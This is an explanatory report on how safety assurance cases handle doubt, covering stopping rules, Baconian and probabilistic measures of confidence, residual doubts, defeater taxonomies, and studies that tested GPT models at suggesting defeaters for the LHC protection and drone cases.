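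Rushby observes that most assurance cases are too large for anyone to comprehend as a whole. A reviewer can still check the steps one at a time if the subclaims at every step imply the claim above. Negative arguments can be checked step by step too, but they are harder to follow because each layer of defeaters switches the goal between proving and refuting, and usually changes "and" to "or". A reader who loses track may think that evidence supports the system when it supports an objection.

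Bloomfield and colleagues also expect several rounds of review to remove errors and undue optimism from a positive case. They quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They don't fully agree, because evaluators may have their own doubts and want to see how the developers dealt with them. In ASCE, anyone who prefers eliminative argumentation can put an exact defeater near the top of the case.

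Goodenough and colleagues prefer to start from doubt, which gives each piece of evidence a stated purpose. In a positive case, a reader may see a design review and a set of logs without knowing why the author chose them.

The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Rushby recommends that reviewers treat a step as provisional while they search for defeaters, asking "what if this happens" or "what if that is not true". Each challenge suggests that the step has a missing case or a weak subclaim. Everyone should wait until the end to accept that the subclaims imply the claim. A team that works this way could begin with doubts and still deliver a positive argument, keeping the refuted defeaters as commentary.

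### When to stop looking for doubts

Because another doubt is always possible, both methods need a rule for stopping. In Assurance 2.0 the rule is indefeasibility, an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Rushby explains it with Bertrand Russell's example from 1912. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If this were an assurance case, Rushby says, a reviewer would fault Alice because she neither considered that the clock might be broken nor looked for evidence about it.

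A belief is indefeasibly justified if the person holding it has considered every contingency so thoroughly that no new information would change it. Rushby adds a more realistic version, in which we cannot imagine any such information. For a safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby require that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision to deploy the system. They apply this standard both to developers deciding whether the case is finished and to evaluators deciding whether to accept it.

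Goodenough and colleagues stop developing a branch when a claim or defeater is so obvious that further doubts about it aren't credible. Unlike indefeasibility, this rule applies to one branch at a time and doesn't require the team to resolve every doubt. The keypad map ends with two open defeaters, about atypical users and atypical conditions, and Goodenough and colleagues present it as an accurate record of how far the argument has got. Under Assurance 2.0, the same case would remain open until somebody refuted or formally accepted those doubts.

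The two rules also treat unimportant doubts differently. Suppose a report says 50 people took part in a keypad trial, and a reviewer suspects there were only 48. The suspicion is credible, so it might keep a branch open under the SEI rule. But it would hardly affect a decision to deploy the device, so the team could reasonably set it aside under indefeasibility.

A team can satisfy either rule and still miss a doubt that nobody has thought of. If Alice checks that the second hand is moving, she has ruled out a stopped clock, but the clock could still be an hour fast. She may feel that no credible doubt remains because that possibility hasn't occurred to her. A team with little imagination, or little experience of similar systems, will reach either stopping point sooner than a better team. This is one reason to search for doubts systematically, for example by using the list of defeaters from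 published safety cases in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025). It is also a reason to record why the team dismissed a doubt, which *Defeater Cards* describes as especially important because it lets reviewers check the reasoning.

Some doubts remain even after a good search. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system designed to tolerate two faults. There is good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but more than two faults could still occur. The team can't refute this doubt, so it must either review the design or accept the risk as a residual doubt.

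## How much confidence do eliminated doubts give?

The keypad map ends with four doubts eliminated and two still open. Goodenough and colleagues judge how much confidence that justifies by counting doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby first judge whether the argument is sound and then, for some purposes, estimate probabilities.

### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as a Baconian probability, written i|n, where i is the number of doubts the team has eliminated out of the n it has identified. For the claim "keypad markings are unambiguous", only the six defeaters at the ends of the branches count. The team has eliminated four of them, so the claim is marked 4|6 on the map.

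A single inference can also have a Baconian probability. The team has eliminated only one of the three defeaters of the inference from clean user logs to clear markings, so that inference has a Baconian probability of 1|3.

The notation 4|6, read as "four out of six", means that the team has eliminated four of the six doubts on its list and two remain. It can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|3 would suggest that only one doubt remains. The ends of the scale also differ from those of ordinary probability. A value of 0|6 means that the team has not yet eliminated any doubts, not that the claim is false. A value of 6|6 means that the team has eliminated every doubt on its list, which may be incomplete.

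The team combines the counts for several parts of an argument by pooling their defeaters and counting duplicates once. In the SEI's four-block program, the counts were 3|4 for rebutting defeaters, 1|1 for undercutting and 0|3 for undermining, which gives 4|8 for the claim.

Goodenough and colleagues use the same program to compare their count with ordinary probability. Suppose each block has a 0.1% chance of containing an egregious error. Before any test, the probability that all four blocks are free of such errors is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. A test that clears three blocks raises it to 99.9%, which looks like little progress. The Baconian probability for the rebutting defeaters rises from 0|4 to 3|4, and they think this better explains why the test should increase confidence. That is a fair point about the test, but the count omits the useful fact that egregious errors were unlikely before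 it, which the ordinary probability includes.

### What the count leaves out

The most obvious objection is that some doubts matter more than others. "The logs are inaccurate" and "the users were atypical" each add one to the total, even if one is far more likely to be true or would do far more damage. Goodenough and colleagues conceded in 2012 that the number should account for likelihood or importance, and said they would deal with this in a later report. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) makes the related criticism that confidence is supposed to rise with each doubt the team resolves, but nobody has defined by how much.

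The count also depends on how the author words the list. Starting from 4|6 for the keypad markings, an author could make any of these changes without learning anything new about the keypad:

- Split the eliminated doubt "the review process was deficient" into three doubts, about the reviewers' training, the time they had and the method they used. If the same evidence answers all three, the count becomes 6|8.
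- Add ten trivial doubts and refute them all. The count becomes 14|16.
- Split the open doubt "the users were atypical" into three open doubts, about age, eyesight and experience. The count becomes 4|8.

Goodenough and colleagues partly answer this in their 2013 paper. They say that the denominator "is not so interesting" and that they care mainly about the remaining doubts, because those explain why confidence is less than total and the team can decide whether they deserve more work. This deals with the first two changes, since the same two doubts remain open in both, but not with the third, where the number of open doubts rises from two to four. A reader has to look at what the remaining doubts are.

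The 2012 report contains a similar example. The four-block program has only two paths through it, so an author could argue over paths instead of blocks. The same successful test then gives 1|2 instead of 3|4, although one source of doubt remains in either version. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Baconian probabilities to compare arguments with different structures.

This makes i|n reasonable as little more than a progress report on one fixed list of doubts. Even then it can mislead, because a team at 6|6 that finds a seventh doubt drops to 6|7, although it now understands the system better. Anyone who wants to use i|n for more than this must first define what the numbers mean. Graydon (2016) takes up this problem in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*.

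Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the number of resolved defeaters might indicate how diligently a team has looked for problems, but warn that people can inflate it with trivially different defeaters. They want engineers to judge a search for defeaters the way they already judge a hazard analysis, by the record of the method and how carefully the team applied it rather than by how many items it found.

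### How much doubt a passed test removes

Good's confirmation measure, log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ], gives the weight of evidence E for a claim C. It compares how likely E is if C is true with how likely it is if C is false.

The table compares two invented tests. In both, C is "the system is safe" and E is a passed test. The last row gives the share of passing systems that are safe, if 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones take each test.

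| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 80% | 5% |
| Ratio | 1.19 | 19 |
| Logarithm of the ratio (base 10) | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| Share of passing systems that are safe | 54% | 95% |

Of the 175 systems that pass Test A, 80 are unsafe, so passing it reduces the doubt from 50% to 46%. Only 100 systems pass Test B, and five of those are unsafe, so the doubt falls to 5%. A developer who thinks only about safe systems would see no difference between the tests, because safe systems do equally well on both.

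In a confidence map, the weakness of Test A would appear as an undercutting defeater, "unless unsafe systems often pass this test". To use Good's measure, the assessor has to estimate how often unsafe systems pass. This seems to be the measure's main benefit, since people who expect a system to pass may never ask how an unsafe one would do.

Running Test A again may not help much. If the runs were independent, about 17 passes would be as strong evidence as one pass of Test B, but an unsafe system that passed because the test never reached its fault will probably pass again for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the evidence already collected. After a series of successful tests, another success would be unsurprising even if the claim were false, so a different method such as static analysis is likely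 to be more informative.

Good's measure describes the weight of the evidence, which is different from the final probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a disease that 1% of people have and a test that never misses it but gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one. Even so, someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, because there are so many more healthy people. A claim may also be very probable because everyone believed it beforehand, even if the evidence added almost nothing.

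### Adding up the doubts

Once evaluators have judged a case to be sound, Assurance 2.0 lets them estimate a probability for each piece of evidence and carry these estimates up the argument. One way to do this is the "sum of doubts" rule. Here, doubt means the probability that a claim is false:

doubt in a claim ≤ sum of the doubts in its subclaims and sideclaim

In a sound argument, the subclaims and sideclaim together guarantee the claim above, so the claim can be false only if at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one is false is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities of being false.

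Suppose the keypad team has 1% doubt that it has mitigated simultaneous presses, 2% for ambiguous markings and 1% for key bounce. It also has 5% doubt about the sideclaim that these are the only design errors to consider. These doubts add up to 9%, so the team can be at least 91% confident that it has mitigated the entry errors.

The team could instead multiply the four confidences, 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, which also gives about 91%. Multiplication assumes that the claims are independent, which is often untrue. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that must keep tasks separate in both time and memory. The same operating system kernel may enforce both requirements, so one fault could defeat both. The sum of doubts is safe to use whether or not the claims are independent. The two methods give similar results when the doubts are small and few, but differ more otherwise. With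 five subclaims and a sideclaim, all at 90% confidence, multiplication gives 53% and the sum of doubts gives 40%.

Under the rule, halving the doubt about markings in the keypad example would add one percentage point to the team's confidence, while halving the doubt about the sideclaim would add two and a half. The team should therefore look for missing design errors before it arranges another review of the markings.

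The totals are much less useful for judging the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which every step rests on four claims, including the sideclaim, and each claim at the bottom has 99% confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives 96% one level up, then 85%, 52% and 7%. Summing the doubts instead gives zero confidence at the fourth level. An argument of that size has only 256 claims at the bottom, and real safety cases can be larger.

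Taken literally, this would mean that more evidence makes a case worse. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that extra evidence often allows an argument to take smaller and better-justified steps. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers of more critical software to check the code against detailed requirements, and to check the detailed requirements against the overall ones. This adds evidence that could be wrong, but each check is more convincing than a single check of the code against the overall requirements. The basic calculation does not account for this, so Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the result by hand.

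They also acknowledge that the estimates depend on human judgement, which varies between assessors, and that modern aircraft are much safer than such calculations suggest. One reason is that an aircraft control system recalculates its outputs many times a second, so it can often correct a small error in the next few cycles. They therefore use the numbers to compare parts of a case and to decide how much evidence a less critical system needs. They leave human evaluators to decide whether the case is good enough.

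### From confidence to a record of safe operation

Even if a figure of 95% were trustworthy, confidence that a system has no critical faults is not the same as a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that testing alone can't show that a commercial aircraft system is reliable enough, because even with 1,000 copies on test, it would take well over 100 years of continuous operation. In practice, aircraft certifiers already have good reason to believe that a system has few or no critical faults before they look at its operating record.

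Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two kinds of evidence in a formula. Let p be the confidence that an aircraft type has no critical faults, and f the probability that a faulty one fails on any given flight. The probability that the type completes n flights without a critical failure is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first part stays the same. If p is 0.9, the type has at least a 90% chance of flying for its whole working life without a critical failure. That may be enough for one type, but a regulator that certified ten types on this basis should expect one of them to be faulty.

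Test flights and early service provide the rest of the confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a result by Strigini and Povyakalo that applies when p is above 0.9. If an aircraft type has already flown more than a tenth as many flights as the prediction covers without failure, its chance of completing all the predicted flights without failure is well above p, even under the worst assumptions about f. A regulator can therefore start with a prediction for a small fleet over six months and use that period's record to support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six.

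However, the method needs a starting confidence above 90%, and adding up the doubts will rarely give that much for a large case. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to reach it by weighing several factors together, so the calculation of future safety still depends on human judgement.

### The NASA review of confidence calculations

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian belief networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a close relative, in which an assessor can leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false. One used weighted averages, and none used Baconian probability.

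Graydon and Holloway first reproduced the example a technique's inventors had published, where they could. They then changed the example, keeping the original weights and formulas where possible, and looked for implausible results.

One of the belief networks calculated confidence in the claim "system S is safe" from evidence that the developers had eliminated two hazards. In the published example, confidence that the hazard analysis was complete was set at 85%, and the network gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the 85% input to 99.9%, the result was 90.0%, and when they lowered it to 0.1%, the result was still 86.4%. By the network's calculation, then, even someone who was almost sure that the analysis had missed something would have good reason to think the system safe.

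Another counterexample, which resembles the objection about splitting doubts, applied a Dempster–Shafer technique to a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, the safety claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard very poor, the score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the technique. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to an unacceptable 0.079.

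Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no published example they could replicate, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for building a plausible counterexample. They also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. One had been studied in an experiment with 31 master's students. In a survey about another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence, but it isn't clear that the experts had any way of knowing.

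Graydon and Holloway conclude that, without strong and direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, there is "no plausible justification" for using these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. They also acknowledge that a few counterexamples can't show how often a technique goes wrong in ordinary use, but they think its inventors are responsible for showing that it works.

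They suggest three tests for a technique that measures confidence. Different people who apply the technique to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should get similar results. Over a long period, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. Baconian probability would fail the second test if anyone treated it as a measure of confidence, because the four-block program scores either 1|2 or 3|4 on the same evidence.

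In their May 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the techniques probably went wrong because they combined two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring confidence in it. (They say all twelve gave implausible results, which slightly overstates what the review found.) In Assurance 2.0, evaluators judge soundness separately. If the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete, they would not accept the sideclaim and would have no reason to calculate a probability.

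The sum of doubts also handles the first counterexample well, because a doubt of 99.9% about the hazard list would leave almost no guaranteed confidence in the claim above it. It handles merged hazards less well. If an assessor assigns a doubt of 1% to each of 19 hazards, the total is 19%. If the assessor then treats them as one hazard and again assigns 1%, most of the doubt disappears. The rule gives consistent answers only if the assessor accounts for how much the merged claim covers. Bloomfield and Rushby said they still intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were fully developed.

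*Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate quantitative measures of confidence to make a safety case look more rigorous than it is.

### Accepting a doubt that nobody can remove

However a team measures its confidence, it will probably have residual doubts, which it can't refute and knowingly accepts. Bloomfield and Rushby admit there is something odd about accepting them. Evaluators ignore residual doubts when they judge whether a case is sound, so they become confident that a system has no critical faults partly by ignoring doubts that might reveal some. The only justification is that the risk from those doubts is insignificant.

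They define risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, so a team has to consider both. Suppose a keypad registers the wrong digit once in every hundred uses because the user is wearing gloves. The team might reasonably accept that, because the device won't continue until the user has confirmed the number, and correcting it takes a few seconds. Suppose also that a worn key silently drops a zero from the dose once in a million uses. If hospitals use the device ten million times a year, about ten patients a year will get the wrong dose, so the team should fix this fault even though it is much rarer.

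Residual doubts can come from different parts of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby show that, if the argument is logically valid and the team has identified all its residual doubts, the probability that a claim is false is no greater than the sum of three terms:

- **Deductiveness doubts:** the subclaims may leave something out. For example, a system that can tolerate two faults might experience three.
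- **Evidential doubts:** a type of evidence may have a systematic weakness, such as human reviewers who sometimes dismiss a real warning.
- **Interior doubts:** a step is valid as a piece of logic but may not suit this particular case.

A team shouldn't accept every interior doubt. If the written justification for a step is merely unconvincing, accepting the doubt may sometimes be reasonable, though improving the justification would be better. If the step itself may be wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the team investigate, because the consequences could be serious. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds contextual doubts, which come from conditions outside the developer's control, and mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage them.

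Assurance 2.0 grades residual doubts by comparing their risk with a threshold for concern:

- A **significant** doubt is above the threshold on its own. The team can't accept it and must eliminate or reduce it.
- A **minor** doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together might exceed it. The team has to keep track of how many there are.
- **Negligible** doubts stay below the threshold even when there are many of the same kind, such as a tool's warnings about programming style.

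ASCE can report how many doubts a case has in each grade. A finished case may contain negligible doubts, and minor ones if their combined risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor doubts of one kind might be acceptable where a hundred would not. If each has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a serious failure, the combined chance is at most 1% for ten doubts and up to 10% for a hundred.

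This could happen with static analysis. A tool may be unable to decide whether hundreds of lines of code are safe, and leave them for people to check. Each mistake by a reviewer might cause a failure only very rarely, but together the mistakes could cause failures unacceptably often. Arguing about each line separately would hide the combined risk. The team needs to reduce the number of undecided lines, for example by using a better tool or a different kind of analysis.

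The estimates behind these grades are often rough. A team can collect statistics on how often its reviewers make mistakes, but it may have no good way to predict what a missed bug would do. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on experts to assess the risks, set the threshold and document both. This leaves room for wishful thinking, especially near a deadline. A grade can also reflect a bad judgement, as it did when the Nimrod project team classed the fire risk H73 as "Tolerable".

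An accepted doubt may also become more serious later. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an encryption key that is long enough today but might not be after advances elsewhere. The likelihood used to justify accepting the doubt would then be out of date, even though nobody had changed the system.

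## Finding the defeaters: checklists, past cases and language models

A team can only count, weigh or accept the doubts that somebody has thought of. Engineers have the same problem in hazard analysis, and they deal with it by going through a design part by part and asking the same questions about each one. What happens if this valve sticks? What happens if this signal arrives late? A search for defeaters can go through an argument in the same way, with one question for each element:

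- **Claim:** what would make this false?
- **Evidence:** how could this result be wrong, out of date or incomplete?
- **Inference:** how could everything below this step be true and the claim above it still be false?

The part of the keypad case about markings has one claim, two pieces of evidence and two inferences, so a reviewer has five questions to ask. The SEI's confidence map contains eight answers, four of them about the inferences.

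In the NASA presentation *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) point out that some published defeaters are simply system failures, such as a loss of power. A competent hazard analysis should already include those. They ask whether searching for defeaters adds to that analysis or replaces part of it, and whether the benefit justifies the cost. Nobody seems to have measured these effects.

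How much a search for defeaters adds to hazard analysis probably depends on the kind of mistake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* separates faulty reasoning in the argument from faulty reasoning about how the system behaves. Hazard analysis should catch many mistakes about behaviour, but someone analysing a keypad for hazards has little reason to ask whether a clean user log came from only three users. A search for defeaters is likely to add most when it examines the evidence and the inferences.

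### A checklist drawn from published cases

Three questions may be too few to help much. In the infusion-pump trial by Jarzębowicz and Wardziński, the reviewer soon stopped using a list of five defeater types because it was too general. A more specific list might work better. Usman Gohar and three colleagues at Iowa State University compiled one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*.

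They looked for papers from 2004 to 2024 that contained both a safety argument and its defeaters. Many papers had part of a safety case but no defeaters, and the team ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including its own work on small drones. Two of them then read the material independently and labelled each new defeater, a method called open coding. They compared their labels and merged those that overlapped, which left seven categories. The table gives one example of each, all about small drones.

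| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The author infers from two one-minute flights that the battery will last for eight minutes |
| Contextual | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery |
| Evidence validity | The tests used to set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulence |
| Requirements | The diagnostics are not designed to check the communications system |
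| Structural | A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup |
| Adversarial | Somebody deliberately jams the communications |
| Uncertainty | Random turbulence stops the drone from avoiding an obstacle |

Most categories have subtypes, which are more useful as prompts than the categories themselves. The contextual category, for example, covers physical and software faults, human errors, wrong configuration, failures of monitoring, and the environment. The prompt "physical faults" might well have led someone on the keypad team to the key that sometimes fails to register a press. The fallacies have 18 subtypes, which Gohar's team took from earlier work by Greenwell and colleagues. One is pseudo-precision, as when someone argues that a drone can fly safely because the forecast is for gusts of 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18.

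The categories overlap, as Gohar's team acknowledges. "There were too few user trials" could be classed as a problem with the validity of the evidence or as a hasty generalisation from it. The overlap matters little for a checklist, because someone using it is less likely to miss a doubt that fits two categories.

The taxonomy also blurs the boundary between defeaters and the results of hazard analysis. Gohar's team distinguishes defeaters, which are weaknesses in the argument, from the results of fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the events that could cause it. But one of the taxonomy's contextual examples is the battery coming loose in flight, which would fit easily into a fault tree. It becomes a doubt about the argument only if a reviewer adds that the safety case does not deal with it.

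The team has tried the taxonomy on one new case, its own argument for a system that decides whether a drone may fly. It has left user studies for later, so there is no evidence yet that reviewers who use the list find more defeaters, or more serious ones, than reviewers who don't. Six arguments is also a small sample, though few companies publish their safety cases. Gohar and colleagues warn that a list built from past cases could limit people's creativity and cause them to miss problems new to the technology.

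### Four kinds of assurance weakener

A group at York University in Toronto uses the broader term "assurance weakener" for anything that reduces confidence in a safety case. Shahandashti and colleagues divide weakeners into four categories, illustrated here with the keypad:

- **Aleatory uncertainty** is randomness that more study won't remove. Fingers sometimes slip.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is a gap in knowledge. Nobody has watched people use the keypad in gloves.
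- **Ontological uncertainty** concerns things that nobody has thought of, so there can be no example.
- **Argument uncertainty** is inaccurate, incomplete or flawed reasoning about the evidence. The author concludes from three users that the markings are clear to everyone.

The York group reserves the word "defeater" for argument uncertainty, whereas Gohar's taxonomy treats aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty as three types of defeater. The disagreement is partly about words, because anyone can restate a gap in knowledge as a doubt about a claim, such as "unless people wearing gloves press the wrong keys".

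The York categories help more with choosing a response than with finding doubts. More data can settle an epistemic doubt but not an aleatory one, for which designers need a larger safety margin or a way to recover, such as a confirmation screen. Ontological uncertainty is a poor prompt for finding doubts, because a missing factor is no longer unknown once somebody names it, but it is still a reason to leave room for surprise in the final judgement.

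### What happened when researchers asked language models

Going through a large case by hand takes a long time. The publicly available safety argument for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, has about 500 elements. This system has to shut down an unstable particle beam before it damages the machine. Engineers also have reason to look for help because, according to *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that they will find every relevant defeater.

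Shahandashti and colleagues in the York group began by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Eight were about how the elements connect, seven were about their wording and meaning, and seven asked the model to write sample elements, such as a claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40 overall and 1.78 for the questions about wording and meaning, the worst of the three groups.

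This is weak evidence that the model could help with a real safety case, since none of the questions was about one. Graydon and Lehman object to such quizzes in general because the answers are in manuals available online.

A better test is whether a model can find doubts that experts have already found. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique defeaters for a claim. They gave it one claim at a time, with no examples or information about the system. The collider argument supplied 61 claims with 103 defeaters, and a safety argument about a drone's battery supplied six claims with 20 defeaters.

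Two of the researchers compared the model's answers with the human lists. The model completely matched more than half of the human defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. The two researchers' ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.)

Many of the 17 missed defeaters challenged an unstated assumption in the claim. One claim, for instance, relied on the collider's controllers detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. A human analyst had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false indication that the beam could continue. None of the model's answers included a doubt about the choice of signal.

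The researchers also kept asking the model for more doubts about the drone battery, and its output included five plausible ones missing from the human list. One was that the drone could use extra power by repeatedly dodging something. The model's example was an attack by birds, which does happen. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints, but Gohar and Lutz did not count these.

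The York group's next experiment had less encouraging results. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, used eight fragments of the collider argument and one about air traffic control. Their prompt explained the notation and told the model to examine each element in turn and decide whether it could have a rebutting, undermining or undercutting defeater. This is close to the systematic search described above. They tried the prompt with and without a worked example, and with and without a description of the system. Two assessors rated the output from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable):

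| | No description of the system | Description included |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One worked example | 2.94 | 3.89 |

The best result, with one example and no description of the system, was rated only "moderately reasonable". Adding a description improved the ratings when there was no example but worsened them when there was one. That pattern may not be reliable, since there were only nine fragments and the assessors agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54).

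*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presents work that is closer to real use. In the main study, published in 2024, his group at the University of Toronto prompted GPT-4 to state, for each defeater, what the flaw is, where in the case it occurs and why it matters. The model generated 171 defeaters for the collider and for an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Reviewers judged about 52% to be specific on all three points and about 5% to be too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

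Viger and his colleagues also asked eight practitioners to use the model while working on safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases, and found the model most useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from people and about 30% only from the model, which suggests that each found some the other missed. Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company, has since added defeater generation to its safety case editor.

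### What the experiments can measure

Gohar and Lutz used an older model than the York group on mostly the same collider argument, yet their results look much better. The two experiments measured different things. Gohar and Lutz checked whether each defeater found by people appeared anywhere in the model's output, so a longer list had more chances to match and bad suggestions carried no penalty. The York assessors rated the model's suggestions directly.

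A match rate is also useful only if the human list is good. A model gets credit for repeating an expert's trivial doubt but not for finding a serious problem that nobody had noticed. In *CoDefeater*, the bird attack counted only because the researchers looked for new doubts separately. Similar wording doesn't guarantee quality either. The York set-up with the worst ratings, 4.72, also had the highest score on one automatic measure of how closely the text matched the human defeaters.

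A model may also have seen the answers in training. The York group drew its fragments from papers published in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data also ran into 2023. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that reformatting the fragments reduced it. The drone battery argument in *CoDefeater* is a better test in this respect because the researchers had only recently written it.

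Usefulness ratings avoid some of these problems but depend on who gives them. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the Toronto group's data, in which two reviewers had scored each part of each defeater as 0 (missing or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 defeaters out of 75, or 56%. Kappa compares this observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

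κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each reviewer gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed about 57% of the time even if they had assigned those scores at random. Kappa is therefore −0.024, slightly worse than chance. Across both systems and all three parts, kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. A figure such as "52% were specific" could clearly have been different with other reviewers, though the low kappa values don't mean that these reviewers disagreed about almost everything.

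Rohlinger and colleagues try to solve this with software that scores the "what" and "why" parts automatically. They trained it mostly on defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike and tested it on the disputed ones. The software averaged 0.84 out of 1 on their main measure, but that measure seems to accept a score that matches either reviewer. If one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2, any answer except 0 would pass. Results ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 when the software was compared with each reviewer separately. It also gave the top score in 169 of its 184 ratings, so it is not much help in deciding which defeaters to skip.

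None of these studies measures very well how much time reviewers spend. If a model suggested ten doubts for each of the 61 collider claims, and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each doubt, the review would take about 100 hours. If the reviewer kept 32% of the suggestions, as Viger's practitioners did, nearly 70 of those hours would be spent on suggestions that never enter the case. That time might still be worthwhile if one of the accepted suggestions prevents an accident, but a count of accepted defeaters doesn't show whether any of them was that important.

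Viger argues that the errors are at least in a safe direction, because a model that invents a doubt only makes the team too cautious, whereas one that invents a fact in support of a claim creates false confidence. This is true of a single doubt, but with hundreds of weak ones, reviewers may run out of time or attention before they reach a serious one. The team may also feel reassured by how many doubts it has refuted. *Defeater Cards* calls defeaters that create this impression "confidence-inflating", and language models make them very easy to produce.

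### Tests with newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their match rates are mainly of historical interest. A current model would probably miss fewer of the defeaters that people identified and suggest fewer silly ones, but no published test seems to repeat these comparisons with a model from 2025 or 2026. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that all the earlier studies of defeater identification it surveys used OpenAI's GPT series. Even Rohlinger and colleagues (2026) analysed defeaters generated by GPT-4.

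*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) reports a small comparison, from March 2025, of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro, in unspecified versions. Bloomfield gave both models a report from Hardens, a project on a digital protection system for nuclear reactors, and asked them to extract the claims and look for defeaters. The two lists shared many of the main risks, such as unsound tools, incomplete requirements and human error. Gemini's list also included doubts about the logic of the safety case itself, while ChatGPT's included missing version control and false confidence caused by the tools.

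Bloomfield then tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have tags. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish and m fish are in both, the estimated population is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The models' lists of about 40 defeaters, used as the two catches, gave an estimate of about 70 in total. Lists of the 20 most important defeaters gave an estimate of about 30. Bloomfield calls the exercise speculative and the figures "not meaningful", and he suggests the approach only as one others might develop.

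The main difficulty is that the formula assumes the two models find defeaters independently, but they learned from much of the same text. Suppose each model lists 40 defeaters and 20 appear on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 80. If shared training data raised the overlap to 32, the estimate would fall to 50, and the search would look nearly complete only because both models had missed the same defeaters.

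### Shared blind spots and who should do what

A model can share blind spots with its users as well as with other models. This is again partly due to the training data, which includes the same standards, textbooks and published cases that engineers learn from. The prompt is probably a bigger problem. An engineer who believes that ambiguous markings, simultaneous presses and key bounce are the only keypad errors will describe the keypad in those terms, and the model may then list many doubts about those three errors. The 10 MHz defeater in *CoDefeater* was missed in this way, because the claim given to the model already contained the assumption.

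Bloomfield similarly found that neither list contained the defeater he considered most important, though the models did identify its general class. He could recognise the gap because he already knew the system. A less experienced reviewer might have answered the general doubt in general terms and moved on.

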